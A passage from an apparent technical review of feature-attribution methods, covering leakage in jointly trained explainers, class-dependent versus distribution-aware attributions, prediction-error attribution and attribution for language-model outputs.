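4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it stops or reaches a maximum number of steps.

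Once the explainer has revealed a feature, it can't hide it again. If it could, it might reveal a patient's troponin level, then reveal the heart scan because the level is abnormal, and then hide the troponin level. The choice of the scan would still show that the level was abnormal.

SUWR provably has no leakage. The first draw has the same distribution for every input, and each later decision depends only on features that end up in the explanation. Hidden values therefore cannot affect the probability of the final selection, however the networks are trained. Oosterhuis and colleagues used reinforcement learning. They sampled full sequences of selections without stopping, then weighted the loss at each step by the probability of stopping there.

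The drawback is that SUWR must choose the first feature before seeing any of the input. This need not be a problem for a table. Suppose the "refund" classifier's reviews are stored in a table with one yes-or-no column per word. SUWR could always uncover the "refund" column first, stop if the answer is yes, and go on to the sentiment words if it is no. When the answer is no, the explanation would show that "refund" was absent, which a list of words kept from the review can't do. If the features are word positions instead, SUWR has to uncover words until it finds "refund", and all of them stay in the explanation.

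Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that SUWR can reproduce every leak-free explainer when all combinations of feature values are possible. In their example where this condition fails, three features always contain exactly one 1 and two 0s. An explainer that keeps only the 1 leaks nothing, because the 1 already determines the other two values. SUWR can't reproduce this explainer, because it may uncover a 0 first.

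On the toy problem where other methods exceeded the leak-free limit, SUWR came close to the limit without crossing it. On photographs of clothing, where it selected patches of three by three pixels, SUWR was more accurate with six patches than a method that uses the same ten patches for every image. On handwritten digits, its advantage over that method almost disappeared beyond 30 pixels.

The sequence of steps can itself be informative. For one image of a 3, the first three patches ruled out every digit except 3 and 8. The fourth patch was blank, which pointed to a 3. When Oosterhuis and colleagues filled it with gray, the prediction changed to 8.

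They call such explanations faithful because the approximator uses only the uncovered patches. The guarantee doesn't extend to a separate black box. If SUWR's approximator learned to imitate one, it would do so using only the uncovered patches, but the black box might have used others.

### Replacing features with plausible values

Hide&Seek lets the explainer see the whole input and trains it together with the approximator, as L2X does. The difference is in what happens to the removed features. For each feature j, the explainer produces a mask value m_j between 0 and 1, and the approximator receives

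z_j = m_j × x_j + (1 − m_j) × x̂_j,

where x_j is the real value and x̂_j is a value drawn at random from the same column of the training data. If the temperature is 30°C, the random draw is 12°C and the mask value is 0.9, the approximator receives 28.2°C. With a mask value of 0.1, it receives 13.8°C. After training, a feature counts as important if its mask value is above 0.5.

Both networks minimize the average of

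−Σ_c y_c log ŷ_c + (λ_t / d) × Σ_j m_j.

The first term is the error in predicting the class, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the approximator's probability for class c. The second term penalizes large mask values, with d as the number of features. The penalty weight λ_t grows with the square of the training time, so the networks learn to predict before they learn to leave features out. When Ellinson and colleagues increased the weight linearly instead, the share of important features that Hide&Seek found fell from 97.7% to 78.4%. Some of its advantage over other methods may therefore come from the schedule rather than from the way it replaces features.

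A zero in place of a temperature can serve as a signal, but 13.8°C looks like any other temperature.

### The café and the missing temperature

Ellinson and colleagues use a café's profit to illustrate the problem. Below 20°C, profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate. At 20°C or above, it depends on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea. Temperature is important every day because it determines which sales affect profit. The researchers call it a switch feature, meaning one that affects the output only through the range its value falls in.

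If an explainer and an approximator train together, with zeros replacing removed features, the explainer can keep the temperature on cold days and remove it on warm ones. The approximator learns that a missing temperature means "warm", so it predicts just as well with one fewer feature. The explanations for warm days then wrongly imply that temperature didn't matter.

The troponin example is similar, but there the information comes from which other feature the explainer keeps. Here it comes from the blank itself, so the trick works even if the same features matter in both ranges. It also works with no other feature, for example if a shop sells ice cream only at 25°C or above.

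Ellinson and colleagues proved that this trick gives a lower training loss than the correct selection whenever there is a switch feature, provided the penalty is small enough that the correct selection would always include that feature. The explainer can blank the feature in whichever range is most common. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the ranges of feature i, the pair can therefore wrongly omit it in a share of cases equal to

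max_k P(x_i ∈ A_k).

If 60% of days are warm, for instance, the explainer can leave out the temperature on 60% of days without losing any accuracy. Training may not find this code, but the worst pair with a lower loss than the correct one is at least this bad. Other codes may omit the feature even more often.

To test this, Ellinson and colleagues used three simulated datasets in which a switch feature is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the bound is 50%. INVASE kept the switch feature in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, while Hide&Seek and REAL-X had a median of 100%. If INVASE had always kept it, it would have found at least 99.8% of the important features, up from between 83% and 90%.

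INVASE's result is close to the bound, but that doesn't prove that blanks caused it. Different features matter on the two sides of the switch in these datasets, so a jointly trained pair could also use the code from the troponin example and omit the switch feature every time. When Ellinson and colleagues correlated the features, INVASE's average ranged from 5.9% to 84.4% depending on the correlation's strength, with only one run per dataset.

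### The same benchmark in three papers

All three research groups used the dataset that Ellinson and colleagues call Syn4. It has 11 independent features. The label depends on x₁ and x₂ if x₁₁ is negative, and on x₃ to x₆ otherwise. Each group trained on 10,000 examples. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Tested by | Switch feature kept | Important features kept | Unimportant share of kept features |
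|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE | Jethani and colleagues | 41.1 | 80.6 | 1.3 |
| INVASE | Oosterhuis and colleagues | 56 | 91 | 10.2 |
| INVASE | Ellinson and colleagues | about 51 | 90 | 4 |
| REAL-X | Jethani and colleagues | 100 | 98.4 | 10.7 |
| REAL-X | Oosterhuis and colleagues | 100 | 99.9 | 41.9 |
| REAL-X | Ellinson and colleagues | 100 | 98 | 15 |
| SUWR | Oosterhuis and colleagues | 100 | 98.0 | 20.0 |
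| Hide&Seek | Ellinson and colleagues | 100 | 99 | 4 |

All three remedies reliably keep the switch feature, but it is harder to say which is most precise. Unimportant features made up four times as large a share of REAL-X's selections in the tests by Oosterhuis and colleagues as in those by Jethani and colleagues, although both used a penalty of 0.05. SUWR selects more precisely than REAL-X according to one group's figures, but less precisely according to the other two groups'. No one has compared SUWR with Hide&Seek directly.

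Hide&Seek took 5 seconds to train and explain 10,000 examples, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

Hide&Seek did worse on real features. Ellinson and colleagues generated labels for the records of 30,000 credit card holders, whose bills in successive months are highly correlated, using the same rules as before and age as the switch feature. On the three datasets with a switch, Hide&Seek had F1 scores of 74, 81 and 71, compared with 57, 74 and 62 for INVASE and 62, 66 and 52 for REAL-X. F1 combines the share of important features found with the share of selected features that are important, and 100 is perfect. But on one dataset without a switch, Hide&Seek scored 67 and INVASE scored 100.

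### Replacements that do not fit

Hide&Seek draws each replacement separately, so the values may not fit together. A customer whose bills are around $5,000 every month might get a replacement of $40 for March. An approximator that has learned how monthly bills normally relate could detect the odd value and infer that the explainer removed March. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but think it is hard to exploit, because the approximator would first have to learn the joint distribution of the features.

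In simulations, Hide&Seek kept the switch feature at least 99.4% of the time, even when the correlation between features was 0.9. Replacements that better preserve the relationships between features didn't help, and on one dataset the share of important features found fell from 98% to 89%.

Partial masks can also leave traces. A mask value of 0.5 can turn a yes-or-no feature coded as 0 or 1 into 0.5, which never occurs in real data.

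Ellinson and colleagues state that leakage would be impossible if every mask value were 0 or 1 and the replacements came from the correct distribution given the kept features. They treat the selection as fixed, but the explainer chooses it after seeing the data, so leakage can still occur. For example, suppose y equals the first of two independent coin flips. The explainer always replaces the first flip and keeps the second only when it matches the first. The flips match half the time, and when they don't, the random replacement for the second flip matches y half the time. The second flip therefore agrees with y in 75% of cases after the replacements, although the original second flip is independent of y. All replacements come from the correct distribution, and the altered flips have the same distribution as the original flips.

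Training would not produce this code, because at least one of the alternatives, keeping the first flip or keeping nothing, always gives a lower loss. So in this example the penalty, not the replacements, prevents encoding.

### Giving these explainers the output

None of the three papers tests its method with the predicted output as an input to the explainer, so what follows is analysis.

SUWR's guarantee would fail if the explainer were given y before its first step, because it could then signal y through the first-word code, and the approximator could learn that code. Giving y to the approximator as well would make the code pointless, but the approximator would then have nothing left to predict and could not train the explainer. The output could still help during training, for example if SUWR learned to imitate the selections of an output-aware explainer. The guarantee would still hold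 because it depends only on the information SUWR receives when it explains.

Hide&Seek would still run if its explainer saw the output, but the explainer could more easily learn to encode that output in its selections. Suppose the input includes 20 irrelevant coin flips and the output is yes or no, with heads standing for yes and tails for no. The explainer can keep the flips that match the output and have the rest replaced with new random flips. On average, it keeps ten flips and 15 end up matching, so a majority vote recovers the output about 99% of the time. Training could favor this code if a correct explanation needed more than ten features.

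REAL-X is the easiest method to use with an explainer that sees the output, because its approximator trains on random masks whatever the explainer sees, and so still cannot learn to infer the prediction from which features were selected. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues prove that a selection based on the input alone cannot, on average, predict the label better than the full input does. This still holds if the explainer also sees the predicted class, as long as the input determines that class. It can fail if the explainer sees the true label or an output that the model sampled at random.

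Like Liang and colleagues' explainer, an output-aware REAL-X could still raise its score by selecting words that fit the prediction, whether or not the classifier used them to make it. A fair comparison with the input-only version would therefore need a classifier with a planted rule, such as one based on the word "refund".

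## Explaining one class or the whole predicted distribution

Suppose a hospital's model uses a discharge summary to predict a 55% chance that the patient will be readmitted within 30 days. An attribution could explain four different things about this result. It usually explains the predicted class, readmission. A user could instead ask which features point to the other class, no readmission. An attribution can also explain the whole distribution, 55% to 45%, including which features make the model uncertain. And if the patient is not readmitted within 30 days, someone may want to know which features account for the gap between the prediction and the outcome.

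In a two-class model, the Shapley values for one class are the negatives of those for the other, because the two probabilities add up to one. With more classes, a feature's values still add up to zero across the classes, but the values for one class no longer determine the rest.

### A set of scores for each class

Jethani and colleagues train FastSHAP's network, which scores every class at once, by drawing the class to explain uniformly at random, regardless of what the model predicted for that input. A class that the model rarely predicts therefore gets as much training as one it predicts often.

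The FastSHAP tests show little about the scores for classes the model did not predict. The image tests removed the highest-scoring patches and measured how often an evaluation model still agreed with the explained model's top class. On CIFAR-10, FastSHAP reduced this agreement the most, to an average of 0.42, compared with 0.52 for Grad-CAM, the best of the seven other methods. The scores for any other class could be wrong without affecting this result. Other tests compared FastSHAP with accurate Shapley values on four tabular datasets, but each dataset has only two classes, so the scores for the second class add no information.

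Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, trained a network that draws one mask per class on photographs that may contain several objects. In training, they merge the masks for all the classes present and apply the result to the photograph. The explained classifier should recognize those classes from the visible part, and its prediction from the hidden part should be as uncertain as possible. Further loss terms keep the masks small and smooth. Training needs gradients from the classifier, so the method would not work with a black box.

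Stalder and colleagues use the true labels to decide which classes are present. That way, the explainer also learns masks for objects that the classifier misses, and they don't need to choose a probability threshold. They acknowledge that predictions might be better for a classifier that often detects objects that aren't there.

For test photographs containing cats, the classifier's average confidence in "cat" was 72.8%. It was 60.6% when only the area in the cat mask was visible and 6.3% when only the area in the dog mask was. For RISE, a method that queries the classifier on randomly masked images, the figures were 49.6% and 41.9%, so its cat and dog maps must have kept much of the same evidence. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) found that many widely used methods have this problem, producing nearly identical maps whichever class they are supposed to explain.

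But the figure for the dog mask is low probably because the mask left almost nothing visible. With 20 classes, guessing would give each 5%. The training objective penalizes the area of masks for absent classes and never rewards them for showing anything. An empty dog mask correctly indicates that there is no dog, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know which parts of the cat look most like a dog to the classifier.

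Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*, get information about other classes by querying the explained model on shortened texts. Their explainer reads the full text and returns a matrix W with a row for each word and a column for each class. A second network proposes which words to keep, and the explained model classifies what is left. If z is a list with a 1 for each kept word and a 0 for each removed one, the explainer has to predict the resulting class from

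softmax(Wᵀz).

The explainer adds up the kept words' weights for each class and converts the sums into probabilities. Because the model can predict different classes for different shortened versions of the text, the explainer learns which words favor each class. The user can then read the column of weights for the predicted class or any other.

To test this, Vo and colleagues took the ten highest-weighted words for a class and checked whether the model returned that class from those words alone. On film reviews, it did 98.1% of the time for one class and 99.0% for the other. For almost any positive review, the explainer can therefore find ten words that make the model return "negative". On news articles with four topics, the rates ranged from 54.6% to 84.7%, compared with 97.9% when the words only had to reproduce the topic the model had predicted.

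Two extracts from one review can thus support opposite verdicts, and neither reveals how confident the model was about the full text.

The quality of the scores can also differ between classes. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) compared attributions with the known positions of planted signals in simulated time series. In seven of eight datasets, the attributions were more accurate for the class with the stronger or longer signal, and in two of them the accuracy score was more than twice as high. Masking is another cause of such differences. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical image classifier whose predictions shift toward "healthy" when parts of the image are masked, even if the tumor is still visible. A method that measures how predictions change after masking could therefore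 score harmless regions as evidence of a tumor.

### Making a class look too likely

In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues give an example of how an explanation for one class can mislead. A discharge summary contains the phrase "pt denies chest pain", where "pt" means "patient", and the full text implies a 55% chance of readmission. An explainer looking for evidence of readmission may leave out "denies", and the remaining words then imply an 80% chance. These figures are illustrative, but three lemmas establish when such distortions can occur. They compare F(y | x), the probability of a label given the full input, with F(y | x_S), its probability given only the kept features' values.

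Lemma 1 concerns explainers that receive the true label. For some explainers of this kind and some data,

average of log F(y | x_S) > average of log F(y | x).

The kept features seem to predict the label better than the full input does. In the example that proves this, x₁ is a random number between 0 and 1, x₂ is always 0.5, and the label is 1 with probability (x₁ + x₂)/2. If x₁ is 0.1, label 1 has a probability of 30%. When the label is 0, the explainer shows x₁, which gives 0 its correct probability of 70%. When the label is 1, the explainer shows x₂ instead. Since x₂ is the same for every input, seeing it alone gives label 1 a probability of 50% instead of 30%. Over all values of x₁, the average log-probability of the true label rises from −0.65 to −0.55.

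Lemma 2, from the previous section, rules this out for explainers that see only the input, or only the input and the predicted class. Such an explainer always keeps the same features for a given input, so the probabilities F(y | x_S) are the same whatever the label is. No fixed set of probabilities can score higher on average than the correct ones, F(y | x). Jethani and colleagues instead prove the lemma with the data processing inequality, which states that processing an input cannot add information about the label.

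Lemma 3 states that an explainer that receives the predicted class can still make that class look too likely for particular inputs. The example has three classes and two features. Feature x₁ is 1 for 80% of inputs, and x₂ is 1 for 50%. Class A has a probability of 100% when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and 50% otherwise. The other two classes share the rest, so the model always predicts A. The explainer keeps x₁ when x₁ is 1 and x₂ otherwise. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a different explainer that keeps the feature that best preserves the probabilities of all three classes.

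| x₁ | x₂ | Share of inputs | Probability of A from the full input | From the feature kept in the proof | From the feature that best preserves the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The explainer in the proof makes A look too likely for half of all inputs. But an explainer that always keeps x₁, regardless of the predicted class, would also turn 50% into 75% in the first row. Any method that leaves out features can mislead in this way. Selecting the strongest evidence for A increases the risk, because in the first and last rows that evidence is the feature that exaggerates A's probability.

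Jethani and colleagues describe a doctor starting a shift who has time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. The model predicts a 52% risk of death. If the highlights contain only evidence for the predicted class, the doctor will miss findings that lower the risk but should still affect the patient's care.

### Scoring features against the whole distribution

Jethani and colleagues' alternative is a distribution-aware method, which scores features by how well they preserve the probabilities of all classes. REAL-X already works this way. They also introduce SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, which compute Shapley values but measure the worth of a set of features S by

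v(S) = −Σ_c p(c | x) log [p(c | x) / p(c | x_S)].

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the kept features give every class the same probability as the full input, and grows as the two distributions differ more. The probabilities come from a network trained on random masks.

The earlier classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 for an empty text, 0.4 for "not", 0.9 for "good" and 0.1 for "not good". The divergences from the full text's distribution are 0.37, 0.23, 1.76 and 0, in the same order. Averaging the reduction in divergence over both orders of adding the words gives "not" a SHAP-KL score of +0.95 and "good" a score of −0.58. Their ordinary Shapley values for "positive" were −0.45 and +0.05. The sign of a SHAP-KL score does not show which class a word supports. "Good" scores negative because the classifier predicts "positive" when it sees that word alone,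 but "negative" for the full text.

FastSHAP-KL is the learned version of SHAP-KL, and its network returns a single set of scores instead of one set per class. SHAP-KL took about 106 hours to explain 2,500 retinal photographs, while FastSHAP-KL took half a minute after 49 hours of training.

### Ten methods on medical data

Jethani and colleagues compared three distribution-aware methods with seven class-dependent ones on three tasks:

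- detecting a heart condition called right bundle branch block from electrical recordings of the heart,
- grading diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale from retinal photographs,
- predicting readmission within 30 days from discharge summaries.

They gave an evaluation model the top-scoring n% of features and recorded the log-probability it assigned to the true label. The final score, iAUC, is the average of these log-probabilities as n goes from 0 to 100, and closer to zero is better.

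The class-dependent methods first explained the true label. On all three datasets, many of them scored higher with some of the features than the evaluation model did with all of them. Either leakage or errors in the evaluation model could explain this. Lemma 2 rules out leakage for SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, so their scores give an idea of how large those errors are. Each exceeded the full-input score on only one dataset, and by less than the class-dependent methods did, so leakage was probably the main cause.

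For the scores below, the class-dependent methods explained the predicted class. SHAP-S replaces the explained model in SHAP with a network trained on randomly masked inputs. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

| Method | Distribution-aware? | Heart recordings | Retinal photographs | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP-KL | Yes | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
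| SHAP-KL | Yes | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| REAL-X | Yes | −0.068 | −1.879 | – |
| FastSHAP | No | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| SHAP-S | No | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| SHAP | No | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| LIME | No | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| Grad-CAM | No | −0.069 | −1.988 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | No | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| SmoothGrad | No | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |

REAL-X has no score for the discharge summaries because its training failed with all five penalty settings tried. Grad-CAM works only with convolutional networks, and the model for this task was a version of BERT.

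The fairest comparisons are between FastSHAP-KL and FastSHAP and between SHAP-KL and SHAP-S, because the methods in each pair differ mainly in what they explain. The distribution-aware version did better on the heart recordings and retinal photographs in both pairs, and slightly worse on the discharge summaries. In a further test on CIFAR-10's ten classes, SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S −1.461.

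Some of the scores are poor in absolute terms. Half of the methods scored below −1.61 on the eye disease photographs, which is the score for giving each of the five grades a probability of 20%. This may be because the test set had equal numbers of each grade, while 73.5% of the photographs in the full dataset were normal. On the discharge summaries, all the methods scored between −0.614 and −0.635, not far above the −0.693 for giving each of the two outcomes a probability of 50%.

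The measure also favors distribution-aware methods. Jethani and colleagues prove that, among explainers without access to the true label, the one with the best possible iAUC is distribution-aware. A higher score therefore shows that a method better preserves the whole distribution, as it was designed to do, but not that it better explains a single class.

### When a user wants evidence for one class

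Jethani and colleagues accept that explaining a single class can be the right choice. Their example is a model that predicts which molecules stop a bacterium from growing. A chemist who wants to design such a molecule needs to know which parts raise the predicted probability that it stops growth, and has little use for the parts that best preserve the model's uncertainty. The class is the same for every molecule, so the choice of class carries no information about a particular molecule. How best to evaluate such explanations is still an open question.

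People affected by a decision may also want one-sided evidence. A rejected loan applicant who asks "why this class?" mainly wants to know which features counted against the application. A list of them can answer the question as long as nobody uses it to judge how close the decision was.

The readmission problem also depends on how the scores are displayed. SHAP can give "denies" a large negative score for readmission. The word disappears only because the explanation keeps the highest scores, and negative scores rank last. Showing the words with the largest positive and negative scores would keep "denies" visible. It would also show whether each word raises or lowers the prediction, which SHAP-KL cannot show. This doesn't work for masks like those of Stalder and colleagues, which have no negative values.

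Jethani and colleagues advise users of class-dependent methods to look at the explanations for every class when there are more than two, but they doubt that people would manage to do so. They did not test how either kind of explanation affects people's decisions.

### Outputs that affect one another

Some models return several related outputs at once, such as all the topics of an email. Seyyedsalehi, Soleymani and Rabiee (2024), in *SOINTER*, point out that in such models a feature can affect one output through another. If a model has learned that two topics usually occur together, a word that suggests one topic can also make the model assign the other.

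Seyyedsalehi and colleagues' explainer takes only the input and selects features for a single output. During training, an extra network accounts for the other outputs by learning which combinations of outputs the explained model is likely to return for a given input. To test whether this helps, they also trained a version whose extra network received only the output to be explained. They kept 30 words per document and measured how well the model reproduced its own tags, using F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

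Including the other outputs raised the score from 0.64 to 0.68 on bibliographic entries and from 0.51 to 0.57 on emails. On film summaries, it lowered the score from 0.31 to 0.24, but the tagging model performed very poorly there, with an F1 of 0.05 against the true tags. The results concern outputs used to train an explainer, so they don't show whether an explainer would benefit from receiving those outputs as input.

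### Explaining the gap between prediction and observation

Explaining a prediction error requires the observed value. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, use the example of a model that predicts a building's energy consumption. If actual consumption is far from the prediction, the operator wants to know which measurements are responsible. Lemma 1's warning about true labels doesn't apply, because the operator already knows the consumption and isn't using the explanation to judge how predictable it was.

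Idé and Abe prove that LIME, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give the same feature scores whether they explain the prediction f(x) or its difference from the observed value y, f(x) − y. These methods measure how the result changes as the input changes, and subtracting a constant y doesn't affect that change.

In their example, f(x) = 2 cos(πx₁) sin(πx₂). Two observations have the same input, (0.5, 0), where the prediction is 0, but one observed value is +1 and the other is −1. The three methods give both observations identical scores, although the errors are in opposite directions.

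Idé and Abe's own method, likelihood compensation, looks for a small change δ to the input that would make the prediction fit the observation. It minimizes

[y − f(x + δ)]² / (2σ²) + a penalty on the size of δ,

where σ² is the typical squared error of the model near that input. The change to each feature is its score. When y is +1, raising x₁ by 0.25 and lowering x₂ by 0.25 closes the gap. When y is −1, raising both by 0.25 does so. The answer isn't always unique, since lowering x₁ and raising x₂ would work equally well in the first case.

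The proofs apply only to the plain difference. Shapley values for the squared error, (f(x) − y)², would generally depend on the observed value y, because expanding the square produces the term −2y f(x).

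## Explaining text generated by language models

A language model usually generates text by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, so anyone computing an attribution has to specify which answer it explains.

Suppose a user writes "I love sushi and pizza. Suggest one dinner", and the model suggests sushi in half of its runs and pizza in the rest. Removing the word "sushi" from the prompt lowers the probability of the sushi answer to 2% (a drop of 3.2 in log-probability) and raises that of the pizza answer to 98% (a gain of 0.7). The word therefore strongly supports the sushi answer and counts slightly against the pizza answer. As in the review with "good plot" and "bad acting", an explainer given only the input cannot determine which answer to explain.

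In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 responses to each prompt. When the model Gemma 3 explained a short animation script, it misstated the range of a function's results in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. The names explain the mistake well, but they don't explain the four correct answers to the original prompt. At these rates, someone who ran each version of the prompt only once would miss the effect about one time in six.

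### Turning a text into a number

LIME and SHAP measure how a number changes when parts of the input are missing, but a language model returns text. MExGen, which Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, introduced, gets a number from a function called a scalarizer. If the model's token probabilities are available, the scalarizer can be the average log-probability of the answer:

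S(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σ_t log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x).

Here y is the answer to explain, ℓ is its length in tokens, and x is the original prompt or an altered one. The answer stays fixed, so chance differences between runs don't affect the score. Because the formula conditions on the earlier tokens, the score measures only what the prompt adds to them. Once the model has written "Sushi", for example, the prompt may add little to its prediction of the rest of the answer.

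Many commercial models return only text. For these, MExGen has the model answer each altered prompt and scores how similar the new answer is to the original answer. In the researchers' example, a model reads a short text about Beyoncé and answers that she "was born and raised in Houston". Without the sentence about her birth, the model answers "Not in the context", which scores 0.01. If the text says only "Born in Houston", the model answers "She was born in Houston", which scores 0.4. If the model samples its answers, some of these differences will be due to chance, and averaging them out takes several answers per prompt.

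The simplest attribution for a part of the prompt is S(full prompt) − S(prompt without that part). MExGen can also use variants of LIME and SHAP that remove only a few parts at a time. MExGen scores whole sentences first, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words, so long documents need fewer queries.

The choice of scalarizer strongly affects the explanation. On news summaries, attributions based on log-probability had rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with those based on text similarity. Log-probability attributions held up best across different scalarizers in the tests, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probability when it is available. But when 88 machine-learning practitioners compared attributions, 57% thought a text-similarity scalarizer explained the model better, and 35% preferred log-probability. The practitioners could judge only whether the highlighted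 text looked right, since they had no way to tell whether the model had used it.

To test the attributions, the researchers removed the top-ranked parts of each prompt, up to 20% of its tokens, and measured how far the scalarizer's score fell. MExGen's version of LIME did better than PartitionSHAP, an existing tool that scores spans of text, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. With Llama 3 answering questions about a paragraph, MExGen's LIME scored 56.4 and PartitionSHAP scored 38.5. PartitionSHAP scored slightly higher on news summaries by the model Flan-UL2, with 33.2 against 32.1. PartitionSHAP had at least as many queries as MExGen in every test.

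The researchers also asked two language models to rank the parts of a prompt by how important they were to the summary each had generated. The models could see the output but had not been trained for this task. Granite 3.3's rankings scored 9.5 on short news summaries, compared with 18.9 for MExGen. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, came closer on another news dataset, with 13.5 against MExGen's 14.1. Both models are well behind current ones, but the result shows that seeing the output does not replace querying the model. Such rankings can also leave out what made other parts relevant, as Llama 3's word lists did.

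MExGen cannot run without an answer to explain, so it offers no test of whether showing the answer to a learned explainer improves attributions.

### A surrogate trained on prompts and responses

A learned explainer can avoid the repeated queries. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents one that takes a prompt, the response and a selection of response sentences, and returns the prompt sentences that influenced the selected sentences.

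The training signal comes from a surrogate, a network that assigns an energy E(x, y) to a prompt x and a response y. The energy should be low if the two belong together. For each real pair, the surrogate minimizes

−log [h(real pair) / (h(real pair) + Σ h(mismatched pairs))],

where h = exp(−E/τ) and τ is a constant that controls how sharply h reacts to differences in energy. Some mismatched pairs combine a prompt with a response from a person or another language model, which teaches the surrogate the explained model's style. Others combine part of a prompt with part of an unrelated response, which teaches it how specific sentences correspond.

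The explainer then gives each prompt sentence a weight m_j between 0 and 1 and minimizes

E(kept sentences, target) − E(remaining sentences, target) + λ × Σ_j m_j.

The first two terms do the same job as the two in Liang and colleagues' objective, and the last keeps the selection small.

This design leaves little room for encoding. The surrogate stays fixed while the explainer learns. In an optional step, the language model answers the shortened prompt, and the surrogate trains on this new response. The new response depends only on the sentences that remain, so the surrogate gets no examples linking the explainer's selection to the original response. The explainer can still choose sentences that merely match the target's topic, because the energy measures compatibility rather than influence. Rezaee and colleagues describe the attributions as observational rather than causal.

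The test of the surrogate used 500 response sentences, each paired with a prompt sentence that supported it and another on the same topic that did not. The surrogate gave the supporting sentence a lower energy than the other in 95.4% of cases. A version trained only to recognize the model's style did so in 57.2%.

The main test of the explainer used short biographies that language models wrote from lists of facts. For a sentence in a biography, each explainer selected facts to explain it. The language model then wrote one new biography from the selected facts and another from the rest. The entailment score measures how much better the first biography supports the original sentence than the second does. The log-probability score compares how likely the model is to write the original sentence from each set of facts. Higher is better for both scores.

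| Explainer | Llama 3.1, entailment | Gemma 2, entailment | Llama 3.1, log-probability | Gemma 2, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based explainer | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.204 |
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| Matching similar wording | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked | 0.120 | 0.240 | 0.145 | 0.225 |
| Llama 3.1, when asked | 0.066 | 0.143 | −0.147 | −0.077 |
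| Gemma 2, when asked | 0.083 | 0.289 | −0.056 | 0.014 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.180 | −0.130 |

The energy-based explainer beat Llama's explanations of itself on both measures. The paper claims that it beats models' self-explanations in general, but Gemma's explanations of itself had the best entailment score of any method in the table. LIME beat the energy-based explainer in every column, but needed about 1,000 queries per prompt. The energy-based explainer needs about 20,000 queries for training and none afterwards, so it uses fewer queries than LIME in total after about 20 prompts.

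A simple search for similar wording did far better than any other method on log-probability, probably because the biographies repeat much of the wording of the facts. Log-probability is also the more direct measure, since it concerns the sentence the model wrote. The case for training any explainer is therefore weak on this dataset.

Rezaee and colleagues compared different ways of training the surrogate but did not test an explainer that is not given the response. Such an explainer could at best identify the facts that usually matter, because its input would not specify which sentence to explain.

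### Predicting the effect of removing a hint

Another approach is to train a language model to predict what would happen if part of the prompt were missing. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the prompts are multiple-choice questions with a hint that names a random option. The researchers recorded the explained model's most likely answer with and without the hint. The explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the answer would then be.

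The explainer's prompt contains the question, the hint and a request to say how the answer would change without the hint. It does not contain the explained model's original answer, so the explainer is input-only. The answers with and without the hint are both the model's most likely ones, so the task involves no sampling.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to explain themselves and each other. They used about 12,600 questions for training and 1,395 for testing. An exact match requires both parts of the prediction to be right. F1 ranges from 0 to 100, and the other figures are percentages.

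| Explained model | Explainer | Exact match | Whether the answer changes (F1) | Answer without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Qwen | Llama | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Llama | Llama | 63.8 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| Llama | Qwen | 56.7 | 71.3 | 67.8 |

Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it, by 25 points for Qwen and 7 for Llama. This ability depended on training, since an untrained Qwen made exact predictions about itself only 8.9% of the time. Li and colleagues interpret the advantage as privileged access, where a model can use information about its own workings that other models lack.

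### What the advantage implies

The advantage could come from the model's outputs alone. Everything the explainer predicts follows from two outputs of the explained model, its answers with and without the hint. A model explaining itself starts as a copy of the explained model, so it may be able to work out both answers by answering the question. An input-only explainer that contains a copy of f has the same advantage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the task resembles earlier tests of whether models have access to their own output distributions.

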